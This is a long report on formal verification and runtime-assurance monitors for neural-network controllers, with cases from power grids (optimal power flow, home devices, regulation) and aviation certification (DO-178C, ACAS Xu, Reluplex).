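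In one simulation, twelve robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side while keeping at least 1.7 units apart. The decision module rejected ten proposed plans, yet every robot arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In another test, groups of F-16 fighters used collision-avoidance networks designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With a monitor enforcing a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe but more than 5,300 feet apart. Runtime assurance let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes because the monitor intervened only when necessary.

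In the largest test, with 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot more than the minimum. That margin is enough in a simulation whose model is exact, but a real gust of wind would use it up. Mehmood and colleagues included sensor errors and random disturbances in some of the robot tests, and the extra calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop. They state that their method assumes an accurate model of the system, which they do not consider "overly burdensome" because conventional control theory assumes the same.

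### When the world leaves the model

Suppose that several neighbours of the battery have put up new solar panels and that on one bright afternoon the real value of $d$ is 0.5. The monitor, still working with a maximum of 0.2, allows $u = 0.3$, and

$$x' = 0.95 + 0.1(0.3 + 0.5) = 1.03.$$

The voltage has violated its limit even though the monitor worked as designed and the proof is correct. The proof's guarantee applies only while $d$ stays between −0.2 and 0.2, and $d$ left that range.

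Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises the main objection to this approach, which is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. He expects guarantees only about "rough approximations" of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. The tool did not guarantee a safe landing, or even rule out a failure caused by a faulty transistor in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so a perfect proof would not have reduced the other four-fifths.

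He accepts that engineers can estimate how often a bridge or a drone will fail, but he insists that these are estimates, usually drawn from past results. That is a fair criticism of the formula $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which Dalrymple and colleagues use to discount a proof for possible errors in the model. The formula is sound, but $\varepsilon$, the chance that the model is wrong at a given step, must itself be estimated. For the battery, that estimate would come from records of demand and sunshine, so the final number depends on the same assumption as a test result, that the future will resemble the past.

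Dickson's most striking examples come from biology rather than batteries. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, someone would have to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading team in 2022 simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. One reader replied that Dalrymple's proposal concerns narrower questions and that Dickson conflates it with bolder claims by others. The reader has a point about regulated industries, since engineers already have good models of cables and aircraft. But Dickson's complaint that measuring the starting conditions is often the hardest part also applies to industry, as HASH found when it tried to describe how medicines reach hospitals.

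Other critics share some of his doubts without rejecting the method. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but that many papers on it "substantially over-claim".

Nora Ammann replies to these critics that a model does not have to be exact. It can give only an upper limit for a quantity, as long as the real value stays below that limit. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it includes everything the real system might do along with some things it never does. The battery's model is already of this kind, since it gives only a range for $d$ and the proof covers every value in that range.

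Over-approximation works, but a wider range restricts the controller more. If the engineers widen the range to plus or minus 0.5, the limit at $x = 0.95$ drops from $u \le 0.3$ to $u \le 0$, and the battery cannot sell any power when the price is highest. A range wide enough for any conceivable neighbour would keep the battery idle most of the time. So the disagreement between Ammann and Dickson is partly about how wide the range needs to be. A range can be both wide enough to trust and narrow enough to be profitable where the physics is settled and years of measurements exist, but this may not be possible where people's behaviour drives the system.

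Ammann also argues that abstractions can be good enough without modelling every detail. Her example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three imaginary springs was enough. She concedes that this abstraction has no certified error bound. The example is also weak evidence for guarantees, because the worst result of modelling the rubber wrongly is a lost point.

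Her strongest argument rests on the two safeguards that the framework adds to the proof, which are monitoring for signs that the model no longer fits and a trustworthy backup. The battery's operator can easily do this monitoring, since $d$ can be calculated from $x$, $u$ and $x'$. Suppose that $d$ had crept up to 0.25 that morning, when $x$ was 0.5 and $u$ was 0.3. The voltage would have risen to 0.555, above the model's maximum of 0.55, and the operator would have known that the model was out of date with almost half the distance to the limit remaining. If $d$ jumps to 0.5 when the voltage is already at 0.95, however, the same check raises the alarm only after the voltage has passed the limit. The rule $u = -2x$ would then bring the voltage back to about 0.87 at the next step, provided that the battery has room. This kind of protection is more useful for a cable, which can usually survive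 a brief overload, than for aircraft, which cannot survive a collision.

A controller with a proven guarantee still needs a monitor because the guarantee holds only under a certain condition, and the monitor tests whether that condition is met. This is a reasonable design, but it means a supplier should not sell the proof alone as a promise that nothing will go wrong.

Ammann also defends the framework's limited deployment periods, and she cites black-box Simplex as a way to keep them very short. Short periods make each proof easier, but they do not by themselves improve the odds over a year, because 365 daily proofs with the same $\varepsilon$ add up to the same yearly bound as one long proof. The odds improve if the engineers use each renewal to correct the model with fresh data. A written model helps because an inspector who knows about the new solar panels can see from it that 0.2 is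 too low.

### How far the methods reach

The figures here come from the sixth edition of VNN-COMP, held in 2025; the seventh was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon. The 2025 competition had seven tools and 25 sets of problems. Each tool ran on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for every problem. The organisers counted a problem as solved if the tool proved the property or found a genuine counterexample. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on some of the problems.

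| Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Turn advice to prevent aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicted settings for a power system | 4,000–680,000 | 63 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
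| Image classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Verifiers solved all 18 problems on the largest network, partly because some of them allowed changes to only a few pixels of the image. The small vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, were much harder, though their proposers had removed the easy problems. Even the largest network has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3. In the competition's language problems, a classifier with 4,000 parameters sorts sentences that a much larger model has already turned into numbers, and the proofs cover only the classifier. α,β-CROWN proved that the trained classifiers met 433 of these properties and violated 647.

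A battery controller with a handful of inputs belongs near the top of the table. The main limit is the closed loop, where the tools must also track the system that the network controls. Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools that were applied to 12 such systems in 2026, including a car keeping its distance, a quadrotor and a cart balancing a pole. The controllers were small, and one of the larger ones had two layers of 256 units. CORA was run on 23 variants, of which it proved 14, refuted seven and could not decide two. One of the 14 proofs succeeded only after CORA's developers cut the range of starting positions to 40% of the original. The proofs typically covered a few dozen decisions. For a battery that acts every five minutes, 50 decisions would cover about four hours.

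Verifiers also have bugs. VNN-COMP included 50 problems with a deliberately hidden violation, so any claim of proof was probably wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the 50 as proved, and CORA reported 18. The organisers did not count these as errors under their strict rule, but when they allowed for rounding differences of up to one in a million, total wrong answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer and not on another because the machines round differently, a problem new to the competition. A battery company that knew about this could deal with it by leaving a tiny margin.

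The organisers would like tools eventually to supply a proof with every positive answer, and some researchers are already working on this. Until then, "verified" in these results usually means that a large program returned that answer, which is weaker evidence than a proof that a small, trusted program can check.

Both competitions report solve rates, but neither measures how much performance a controller loses when its designers make it easier to verify. The small vision transformers offer a hint. Their proposers reduced the number of layers and trained the networks to resist tampering, and the networks reached accuracies of 60% and 62% on a standard set of images, where ordinary networks commonly exceed 90%. The gap reflects the networks' tiny size as well as the training, and a battery controller with a few inputs is unlikely to lose as much.

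In a more relevant comparison, Sasaki and colleagues tested two networks that steered a simulated robot around an obstacle to a goal. One had been trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA proved both safe, taking 2.3 seconds for that network and 411.6 seconds for the ordinary one. The set-based training made the proof about 180 times faster, and the robot still reached the goal and avoided the obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues do not report whether the robot also used more energy or took a longer path, which a buyer comparing the two controllers would want to know.

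## Do power grids need proofs, and have verified controllers been used there?

The rules for electricity grids in Great Britain, the EU and the US do not require formal proofs, and no operator has publicly reported running a verified AI controller on a live grid. Grids still look like a natural first market for verified AI, because their operators already work to strict physical limits. Researchers have proved a good deal about machine-learned models that could replace one of the operators' main calculations. They also report how much performance is lost in obtaining the proofs, which the verification competitions do not.

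### Keeping supply equal to demand

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to match demand at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the turbines that spin in step with the grid slow down, and the frequency falls below its normal value of 50 cycles a second in Europe or 60 in North America. If it falls too far, automatic switches disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. At half-time in England's Euro 2020 football match against Germany, British demand jumped by about a gigawatt as viewers switched on their kettles, according to NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam*. A gigawatt would power about 330,000 three-kilowatt kettles.

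Operators deal with such a jump in stages. In the first second, generators and batteries under contract change their output automatically. Over the next minutes, control room staff tell power stations to produce more or less. Meanwhile, every line has to stay below its maximum current and every place on the network within its voltage limits. The grid must also have enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of any one large generator or line.

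ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3. Saving 1% of that would be worth £70 million a year, more than the £59 million ARIA set aside for four years of Safeguarded AI. But that year included the worst of the gas price crisis, and 1% of Dalrymple's later figure of £3 billion is £30 million. Much of the bill pays for fuel or compensates wind farms for shutting down when the lines are full, and better software can reduce only the part that comes from caution and slow calculation.

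### Why the calculation is slow

The calculation in question is optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest way to run the generators without breaking any limit. Engineers call each junction of the grid a bus. At bus $i$, let $p_i$ be the power generated, $c_i$ its cost per unit, $d_i$ the demand, $v_i$ the voltage and $\theta_i$ the timing of the voltage wave. The numbers $Y_{ij}$ and $\delta_{ij}$ describe the wire between buses $i$ and $j$. The problem is then

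$$\min \sum_i c_i\,p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_i - d_i = \sum_j v_i v_j |Y_{ij}| \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j - \delta_{ij}) \ \text{ at every bus } i,$$

together with a similar set of equations for reactive power (the part that flows back and forth without doing work) and the limits on generators, voltages and lines.

The full problem, called AC optimal power flow, is hard to solve because it contains cosines and products of voltages. A solver has to approach the answer in many small steps, and it may settle on a solution that is cheaper than its neighbours but not the cheapest overall. A common shortcut, the DC approximation, treats every voltage as constant. The resulting problem is linear and quick to solve, but it can't help with the battery on the local network, whose main danger is pushing the voltage out of range.

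Computing one solution is manageable, but operators would like thousands, one for each combination of forecast and possible failure. To use invented numbers, if each solution took ten seconds, one computer would need more than 11 days to examine 1,000 failures under 100 forecasts of wind and demand. A neural network trained on solved examples produces an approximate answer in a single pass, without the intermediate steps. If it were 140 times faster, the same study would take about two hours.

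### What the worst case looks like

A neural network whose answers are nearly always right may still break a grid limit for some patterns of demand. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to calculate how large these violations could be. It used the DC approximation on seven test grids of 9 to 300 buses and let each customer's demand vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The neural networks were small, with three layers of 50 units, and had 80% of their weights set to zero to make the proofs easier. Their average error in generator output was below 1% on the test cases.

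Venzke and colleagues then translated each network into a set of linear equations with a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU unit, and used an optimiser to search the entire range of demand for the worst violation. On the 118-bus grid, it found that a generator could exceed its limit by almost 1,000 megawatts, or 23.5% of the grid's maximum demand. The worst line overload was 511 megawatts, nearly 33 times the worst found in 100,000 sampled cases, which was 15.6 megawatts. Because both methods examined the same networks, this is about the best evidence for Dalrymple and colleagues' case against testing. For the 57-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues proved that no permitted demand could overload any line.

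The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range, so a company may be able to reduce them by training a network on a wide range of demand and using it only on a narrower one. On three of the grids, trimming 8 percentage points from each end cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. Another method has to take over whenever demand leaves the narrower range.

With the full AC equations, exact answers soon took too long to compute. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, quote an earlier team that could not find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours. More recent work uses an upper bound on the violation, which is easier to compute than its exact size.

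The most complete example is by Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. During training they penalised both the network's errors on solved examples and the worst violation that linear bound propagation could not rule out. Afterwards they ran α,β-CROWN repeatedly to test upper bounds on the violation, lowering the bound after each successful proof and raising it when the proof failed or time ran out. The table shows their results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. Speed is relative to PyPower, an open-source solver, and the violation is the furthest any voltage could go past its limit, as a multiple of the normal voltage. The last column is a score for how close the cost came to the solver's. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for ordinary training and the second for training with the worst-case penalty.

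| Buses | Units in each of 3 layers | Speed-up | Proved ceiling on voltage violation | Cost score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 6,780× | 3.44 → 0.13 | 97.2% → 97.2% |
| 118 | 100 | 10,754× | 1.32 → 0.38 | 99.9% → 98.8% |
| 300 | 150 | 40,347× | 2.73 → 0.37 | 97.8% → 95.8% |
| 793 | 250 | 60,397× | 53.0 → 0.35 | 97.4% → 98.8% |

The 53.0 is not a realistic figure, since no real bus could reach 53 times its normal voltage and the worst violation among 5,000 test cases was 0.01. It probably reflects how loose the bounds become on a network trained without regard to verification. Training with the penalty made the bounds far tighter, but 0.35 is still a third of the normal voltage beyond a limit that usually allows a deviation of 5 or 10%. Giraud and colleagues concede that it may have to come down before wide use. The real worst case for that network lies between 0.05, the largest violation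 in its tests, and 0.35, and that range is too wide for the certificate to be of much use to an operator.

These experiments also measured the loss in performance. With the penalty, the cost score fell by two points on the 300-bus grid and rose slightly on the largest one. But on the largest grid, the network trained with the penalty was less accurate at meeting demand at individual buses. Its accuracy was about 85% for ordinary power, compared with 90% without the penalty, and 72% for reactive power, compared with 82%. Training took 28 hours instead of 20. The loss was therefore modest in the cost score and larger in accuracy, and the resulting guarantee is not yet good enough to use.

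Part of the difficulty is the size of the networks. In *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026) started with a tiny network and added ten units to each layer until its error stopped falling. For the 118-bus grid, this produced a network with two layers of 50 units, where other researchers had used as many as 1,024 per layer. The cost of its solutions was within 0.05% of the optimum, and it had 31,900 parameters, against 498,000 for the networks they compared it with. They argue that small networks are necessary for verification but did not verify any, and the verification competitions suggest that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

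Khandelwal and colleagues also tried capping any predicted value that exceeded its limit. This removed every limit violation and raised the cost gap only to 0.07%. But the capped predictions still failed to balance power at each bus, by about 4 megawatts on average, using the usual scale for this test grid. A predicted voltage that doesn't satisfy the power equations is not the voltage the grid will have, so capping the prediction does not keep the real voltage within its limits.

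All of these proofs assume a particular layout of the grid. If a storm takes out a line, the equations change and the guarantee no longer applies. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) extends verification to neural networks that choose which lines to switch, measuring the worst case by how much demand the operator would have to cut off.

### Checking each answer instead

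An operator may not need a proof about the neural network. Once the network proposes generator settings, the operator can run an ordinary power-flow calculation to find the resulting voltages and currents. This is much quicker than optimal power flow because it has nothing to optimise. If the result breaks a limit, the operator rejects the proposal and runs the conventional solver. This is runtime assurance, with the power-flow calculation as the monitor and the solver as the backup.

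Giraud and colleagues tested a second kind of network, which predicts only the generators' settings and leaves the rest to a power-flow calculation. It was 40 to 140 times faster than the solver, and power always balanced exactly. Adding the worst-case penalty did not change its cost score on any of the four grids, so the penalty caused practically no loss of performance here.

The proofs for this design are narrower, however, covering only the generators' output and the voltages next to them, because the power-flow step has no fixed formula for a verifier to bound. Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can hold generators within their limits anyway, but can't directly set line currents or voltages elsewhere. The proofs therefore cover the quantities that need them least. On the 300-bus grid, the penalty nearly halved the proved upper bound on generator violations, but the worst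 line overload in the tests grew by almost half, which the certificate would not show.

The newest large models can be paired with a conventional solver that computes the final answer. *GridSFM* (2026) describes a single model that works on many different grids, including ones whose layout has changed. When the limits must hold exactly, the paper suggests using the model's prediction as the solver's starting point, which cut the number of solver steps by a factor of about 7.5 on a test grid modelled on Texas. This gain is smaller than 60,000 times, but the operator can keep the solver it already trusts. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2026) tests the same model on synthetic grids for Texas and South Carolina, with 500 scenarios each, and reports every kind of limit violation alongside the cost.

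In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) builds the correction into the model through a final layer that repairs each answer until it satisfies the constraints. *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (2026) attributes many failures under unfamiliar conditions to a lack of feedback, since existing methods do not use the violations found by a power-flow calculation to revise the settings.

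All this weakens the case for proofs in the control room. An operator with a minute to spare can check the answer it is about to use, based on current demand and grid layout rather than a range chosen months earlier. A proof about the network is more useful when there is no time for that check or nobody has the data for it.

### A thousand small devices

Devices in people's homes fit that description. A battery, heat pump or car charger has data from its own meter and little else. SAGEflex, the Oxford project for ARIA, aims to coordinate them. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, calls the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" in the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*. He reasons that the technique has succeeded in other fields and power researchers have studied it extensively, yet neither system operators nor the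 companies that pool small devices have adopted it. *ARIA SAGEflex* cites an International Energy Agency initiative's estimate that the potential saving is $270 billion of network reinforcement worldwide by 2040.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Learned coordination also requires companies to install compatible devices and persuade households to give up some control. Neither page cites a survey of operators that would distinguish the effects of these obstacles from those of the missing guarantees.

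*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) presents the project's main technical result, a training method tested on a standard model of a local grid with 123 buses. Each of 1,000 simulated homes had its own neural network, which controlled one device. In use, each network sees only local information and does not communicate with the others, but during training they all share a model of the wires. In each training round, the method calculates the voltages that the 1,000 decisions jointly produce, works out how each decision contributed to any violation, and adjusts the networks accordingly. It also raises the penalty for violations that persist.

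Training took 15 minutes on one workstation, three to five times faster than comparable methods that also use a model of the wires. In new test conditions, the networks had among the lowest costs and fewest violations of the methods compared. These results show that a thousand devices can learn to stay within shared limits without communicating, but they don't prove that the devices always will. Zhou and colleagues aim to minimise violations, which is a weaker goal than ruling them out.

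Proving that many home controllers together stay within grid limits would be considerably harder than proving it for one. If 1,000 homes each charge at 5 kilowatts, they add 5 megawatts to the local grid, and together they can exceed a limit that no single home could. The verifier would have to bound all 1,000 neural networks together, along with the power equations that connect them. Giraud and colleagues verified one neural network at a time.

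Network companies have a simpler option, the dynamic operating envelope. The company calculates how much each customer may import or export during the next period and sends that limit to the customer's device, which can operate freely within it. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Unlocking Additional Flexibility at Grid Edge* (Jalilian, Deka and colleagues, 2026) looks at how to get more use out of such limits while protecting the network. The battery company's whole safety specification would be one number that changes through the day. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce it, so nobody would need to verify the neural network behind that code.

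The disadvantage is that the company has to set the envelopes for the case in which all the neighbours use their full allowance at once, so on most days some of the wires' capacity goes unused. A verified group of controllers could use some of that spare capacity, and the value of the spare capacity is the most that a proof could be worth there. None of these studies estimates that value.

Very fast grid services also leave no time to check a controller's answer before acting on it. SAGEflex lists a second result, in which a learned controller adjusts an AI data centre's power use to steady the grid's frequency. According to *GridFlexDC*, Oxford University Innovation's licensing page for the method, buyers of this service want the change in less than a second and within a tight tolerance. Oxford University Innovation, which has a commercial interest in the method, estimates that a one-gigawatt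 data centre could offer 500 megawatts and earn £17 million a year in Great Britain, or about £34,000 per megawatt. The grid rarely calls on the service, using less than 1% of capacity in Great Britain in 2024. This matters for the case for proofs because a controller that seldom acts accumulates little evidence from experience, and a large disturbance may be its first real test.

Researchers have started to provide guarantees for this kind of controller. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) deals with small local grids, where a few devices must hold the frequency steady on their own. It cites earlier work that used barrier certificates to keep a power system stable after a disturbance. Such a controller has few inputs, so the verification tools can handle it.

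### What the rules ask for

Most grid authorities do not approve control software in advance. In Great Britain, the regulator Ofgem licenses the companies that own the networks and the public body that balances the grid, the National Energy System Operator. Licences and industry codes set limits on frequency and voltage and require the grid to survive the loss of a major line or generator. The companies choose the software and are responsible for the result. A battery owner needs the local network company's consent to connect, and usually supports the request with test results and a limiter that fails safely.

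The EU's rules on system operation similarly oblige transmission operators to keep the grid secure after losing any single element. The EU's AI Act will add requirements such as risk management and human oversight for AI in safety components of the electricity supply, but lawmakers have postponed its duties for high-risk systems. In the US, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that become binding when the federal energy regulator approves them. These standards require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, employ certified control-room staff and control changes to critical software. NERC's papers on machine learning in control rooms are advisory.

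These rules neither require a formal proof nor forbid operators from relying on one. This is a problem for the bet, because grid operators must do their security assessments whatever software they use, so a proof adds to their costs unless it lets them run the grid more cheaply.

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (second edition, 2026) comes closest to describing the gap that a proof could fill. It states that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", giving neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples, and warns that AI in connected infrastructure could cause power cuts if companies manage it badly. Yet Ofgem considers the existing rules adequate and offers only good practice, such as clear accountability and independent challenge.

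Ofgem's statement is right about testing. But a verifier can check a small network on every input within a stated range, and the guidance does not distinguish a battery controller with five inputs from a chatbot. A supplier of verified controllers would want Ofgem to make that distinction, because otherwise a proof counts for no more than a good set of tests.

Ofgem puts more weight on explanation. The August 2026 edition of its *AI Reg Lab*, which reports lessons from industry workshops, advises companies to keep humans accountable for outcomes and not to rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it. A certificate doesn't explain why a battery discharged at a particular time, but it lets an engineer dispute the model's assumptions, which may be more useful scrutiny for a controller that acts every few minutes.

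The rules could still change. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), on the February workshop, reports participants' view that AI's benefits will come only once companies have shown that they meet safety and security expectations. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox* describes a 12-month pilot for testing AI systems under supervision before live use. Ofgem's *AI assurance in the energy sector* invited comments until 12 August 2026 on whether present approaches are sufficient or the industry needs more guidance on "outcomes-based" assurance. That wording favours evidence about results over any particular method. It would allow a proof, but a good operating record might satisfy it just as well.

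### What operators use today, and who pays for a failure

Ofgem's guidance describes how British energy companies have moved since May 2025 from early AI pilots to growing operational use in forecasting, network planning and operation, maintenance and customer service. Most of these uses advise people or conventional software, which can catch a wrong answer before it affects the grid. Flexible data centres involve more direct control. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports a demonstration by the start-up Emerald AI, working with National Grid and others, in which data centres automatically cut their power use at times of peak demand while protecting urgent computing jobs. The evidence was performance in trials, not a proof.

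Lucy Yu, the government's adviser on AI in clean energy, drew on more than 80 survey responses and 40 interviews about AI in the electricity networks for her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026). A survey of that kind could also have established whether operators would pay for a guarantee, which ARIA's pilots left open.

An operator's attitude to risk depends largely on who pays when something fails. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and within moments a gas power station and the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost much of their output. About a million customers lost power, and trains were stranded for hours. One cause was an instability in the wind farm's control system. The two generating companies and a network company agreed to pay £10.5 million into a fund for consumers, about £10 for each customer cut off. Passengers and businesses bore most of the remaining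 cost.

Customers also receive most of the savings, because the system operator passes balancing costs on to them through their bills. An operator that cut the £7 billion cost by 1% would keep little of the £70 million saved, but its managers would have to answer for any blackout that followed. They therefore have good reason to stay with methods they know. The risk of blame also gives a proof some value even where no rule requires one, because it would help the engineer who approved a new controller justify the decision afterwards.

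A proof about the wind farm's control system would have helped only if the proof's model of the surrounding grid had allowed for a disturbance like the one that afternoon.

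## What does aviation accept as evidence for a learned component?

A grid operator mostly chooses its own software and answers for the result, but an aircraft maker must first convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Aviation customers therefore already pay for a great deal of assurance, which puts aviation closer than the grid to the market the bet needs. The rules for hand-written software even let a proof replace some tests. But neither authority is publicly known to have approved a neural network for a civil function whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and the main standard for learned software was still unfinished in mid-2026.

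### How airborne software gets approved

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12C. The standard isn't law, but the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show compliance, and most makers of airborne software follow it. The software's assurance level depends on what would happen if it failed, and that level determines how many objectives the makers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

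| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage target |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

None of the objectives is a failure rate. Authorities expect a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,000 years to log that many. Aviation engineers accepted long ago that passing tests proves little about rare failures, as Dalrymple and colleagues argue about AI, so they asked for evidence of how carefully people built the software.

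Much of that evidence is traceability. Engineers write requirements for the software and refine them until a programmer can turn each one into code without further decisions. Every requirement must trace to code and tests, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. The backward link is meant to catch unintended functions, which is code that does something nobody asked for.

A trained network breaks this chain. Take the requirement that an aircraft must turn when another is straight ahead and closing. In ordinary software, an inspector can find the lines that do this. In a network with 13,000 weights, nearly every weight affects every output, so the inspector can't identify which weights carry out the requirement or rule out that some also do something else. An applicant could class the weights as data, which DO-178C allows for configuration files, but would still have to show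 that the values are right.

Test coverage also stops being a meaningful measure of how thoroughly the software has been tested. The program that runs a ReLU network is a short loop whose one important decision is whether a sum is above zero. A single test that switches some units on and leaves others off exercises both outcomes, so the applicant could meet even the level A target for that decision almost at once, even though the test tries only one of the vast number of combinations of active and inactive units.

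*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of the existing standards to the change from requirements-driven to data-driven development. NASA's 2021 slides for the committee writing a new standard include the lack of a guarantee against unintended functions among the problems EASA had to solve.

### Where proofs already count

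DO-333, a supplement that RTCA published alongside DO-178C, lets an applicant use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must never report a property as true when it might be false, and the applicant must justify every assumption. Applicants who drop tests lose the coverage measurements those tests provide, so they must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and the code contains nothing beyond them. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about a program holds only if the processor runs it as described. Airbus has used proofs for some of its hand-written flight software.

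DO-333 seems to suit small networks, since a verifier can check properties that an inspector cannot check by reading the weights. But a network can behave oddly in situations the requirements don't cover, so complete requirements matter more than they do for hand-written code. The condition on false proofs is also hard to meet. In the 2025 verification competition, two of the leading tools reported proofs on problems with deliberately hidden violations.

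### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known attempt to prove properties of a learned aviation component concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. It belongs to a family of systems meant to replace the collision-avoidance equipment on today's airliners. Its designers treated an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty, calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, and stored the results in a table.

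The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and the designers worried about fitting it into certified avionics. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement made of 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units. It takes in the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

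These networks are unusually good candidates for verification because they imitate a table where people can look up the right answer, a reference that few learned controllers have.

Reluplex searches for an input that would break a property, and if no such input exists, the property holds. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, its input and its output. The rest of the network is linear, so it can be handled by the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex monitor design. Reluplex lets the two values of a unit disagree at first and then repairs them one pair at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after a pair has needed five repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

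*Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* first compares Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. The best of the other solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The paper then tests Reluplex on ten properties that were more realistic.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
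|---|---|---|---|
| A distant, much slower intruder keeps the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 out of time | 110 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| An intruder directly ahead never produces "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 11 |
| A near intruder approaching from the left produces a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 |
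| Three further checks of consistent advice | 1 each | All proved | 83 |
| With large vertical separation, no strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |

The runs that finished took about ten days in total. The 35 violations in the second row came from a mistake in the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The violation in the last row was a real fault in which the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the plan was to retrain the network.

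Verification tools have since become much faster, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem based on these networks in the 2025 competition. Reluplex also used rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error don't guarantee a correct answer. An authority applying DO-333 strictly would therefore have had reason to refuse Reluplex's proofs.

### Proved properties and real collisions

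A larger problem is that the ten properties only cover single pieces of advice. An aircraft that starts to turn when it should can still collide if the advice changes ten seconds later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions over a whole encounter.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from every situation in which two aircraft at the same height are within 500 feet of each other. They calculated which situations one second earlier could have led there, then one second before that, and so on. If the chain ended before reaching the start of an encounter, that collision could not happen. If it reached the start, where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the networks had allowed a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds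 and headings before passing them to the networks. The proof then only required running each network on a long list of rounded inputs, without bounding its output.

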